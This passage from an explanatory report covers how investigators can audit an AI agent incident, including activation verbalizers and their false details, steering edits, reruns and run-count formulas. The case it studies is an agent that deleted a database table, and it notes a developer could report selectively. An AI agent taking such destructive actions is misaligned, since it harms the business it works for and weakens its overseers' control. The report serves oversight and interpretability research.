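Their systems reached 0.6 to 0.8, but this score is not the share of statements that are true. Training rewards descriptions that help rebuild the activation, and some of these contain false details. For example, the verbalizer might describe a passage about a historical dynasty as mentioning a particular king when it doesn't. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise readers to trust general themes and claims that recur at neighboring tokens more than specific details.

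The researchers also tested whether editing a description could change what the model did. The verbalizer's description indicated that Claude planned to end a rhyme with "rabbit". They changed the description to refer to a mouse, turned the difference into an activation and added it to the model. This worked only about half the time. A failure doesn't prove the description wrong, since the plan might also be present in parts of the model that the edit didn't reach.

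The verbalizer's descriptions are most useful when they suggest something an ordinary rerun can check. An early version of Opus 4.6 once replied in Russian to a message written in English. The message mentioned vodka, which might have explained the switch, but the descriptions referred to Russian even before that word. When the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne", the model still replied in Russian. They eventually found faulty training data that paired prompts translated into English with replies in other languages.

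Later work gives more reasons for caution. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites Anurin's finding that publicly released verbalizers largely summarize the text the model is reading and often invent quotations from it. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a related objection, that a verbalizer may guess the surrounding text from an activation and restate it. If so, its description would add little to the transcript.

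*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) develops tests of whether verbalizers can reveal that a hint misled a model or that a model made something up without saying so. The paper's improvements raised performance and reduced false claims. But training a verbalizer for longer sometimes made it worse at these tasks, so developers need to test the version they use in an investigation.

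### What these tests require

| Requirement | Why it matters | What the shop would need |
|---|---|---|
| The same model weights and settings | Another version may act for different reasons | Continued access to the exact version its agent used |
| A restorable environment | The agent must receive the same information as before | A database copy from before the deletion, the same tools and the original timestamps |
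| Enough runs | Chance can hide or imitate an effect | Money for hundreds or thousands of runs |
| The raw trace | Sentence tests require reading and editing it | The developer's help, or a model that returns its reasoning |
| Internal activations | White-box tools can't work from text | The developer's help, or a model the shop runs itself |

The shop could test whether the table's name affected the agent's choice without seeing any raw reasoning, if it restarted the agent early enough. It would need to disconnect the copied database from its live systems so that the reruns couldn't cause a second accident. The original tool output showed that the last change was eleven minutes old, so the restored system's clock should be set to produce the same gap.

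Investigators can lose access to the original model, as they did in the Hugging Face inquiry, so a developer that expects an investigation should keep the weights. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* points out a similar problem with white-box tools, since developers train a verbalizer for one specific model but an auditor may receive a copy with further training.

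The number of runs depends on the size of the effect. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the usual 95% level, an investigator needs roughly

7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

runs of each version. Detecting a fall from 62% to 52% would take about 380 runs of each, and a fall from 62% to 58% about 2,350. The shop's 200 runs were more than enough for the corrected name but far too few to settle whether removing the sentence had a small effect.

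Rare actions are harder to study. If an agent deletes the table in only 1% of reruns, there is a 13% chance that 200 reruns will contain no deletion at all, so failing to reproduce the incident wouldn't prove that the setup was wrong. Restarting the agent from a point closer to the deletion may produce more deletions, but it could miss earlier causes.

Testing every sentence takes many more runs. The traces in *Thought Anchors* averaged 144 sentences, so generating 100 continuations from each sentence would take about 14,400 runs for one average trace. An investigator with a limited budget should test the suspected circumstances first, then test individual sentences only if their effect would change the recommended fix.

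Outside investigators will often depend on the developer to run these tests. The investigators should choose which factors to vary and how many runs to do, and ask for the results of every version tried, including those that made no difference. Otherwise, a developer could try twenty changes and report only the one that made its model look confused rather than reckless.
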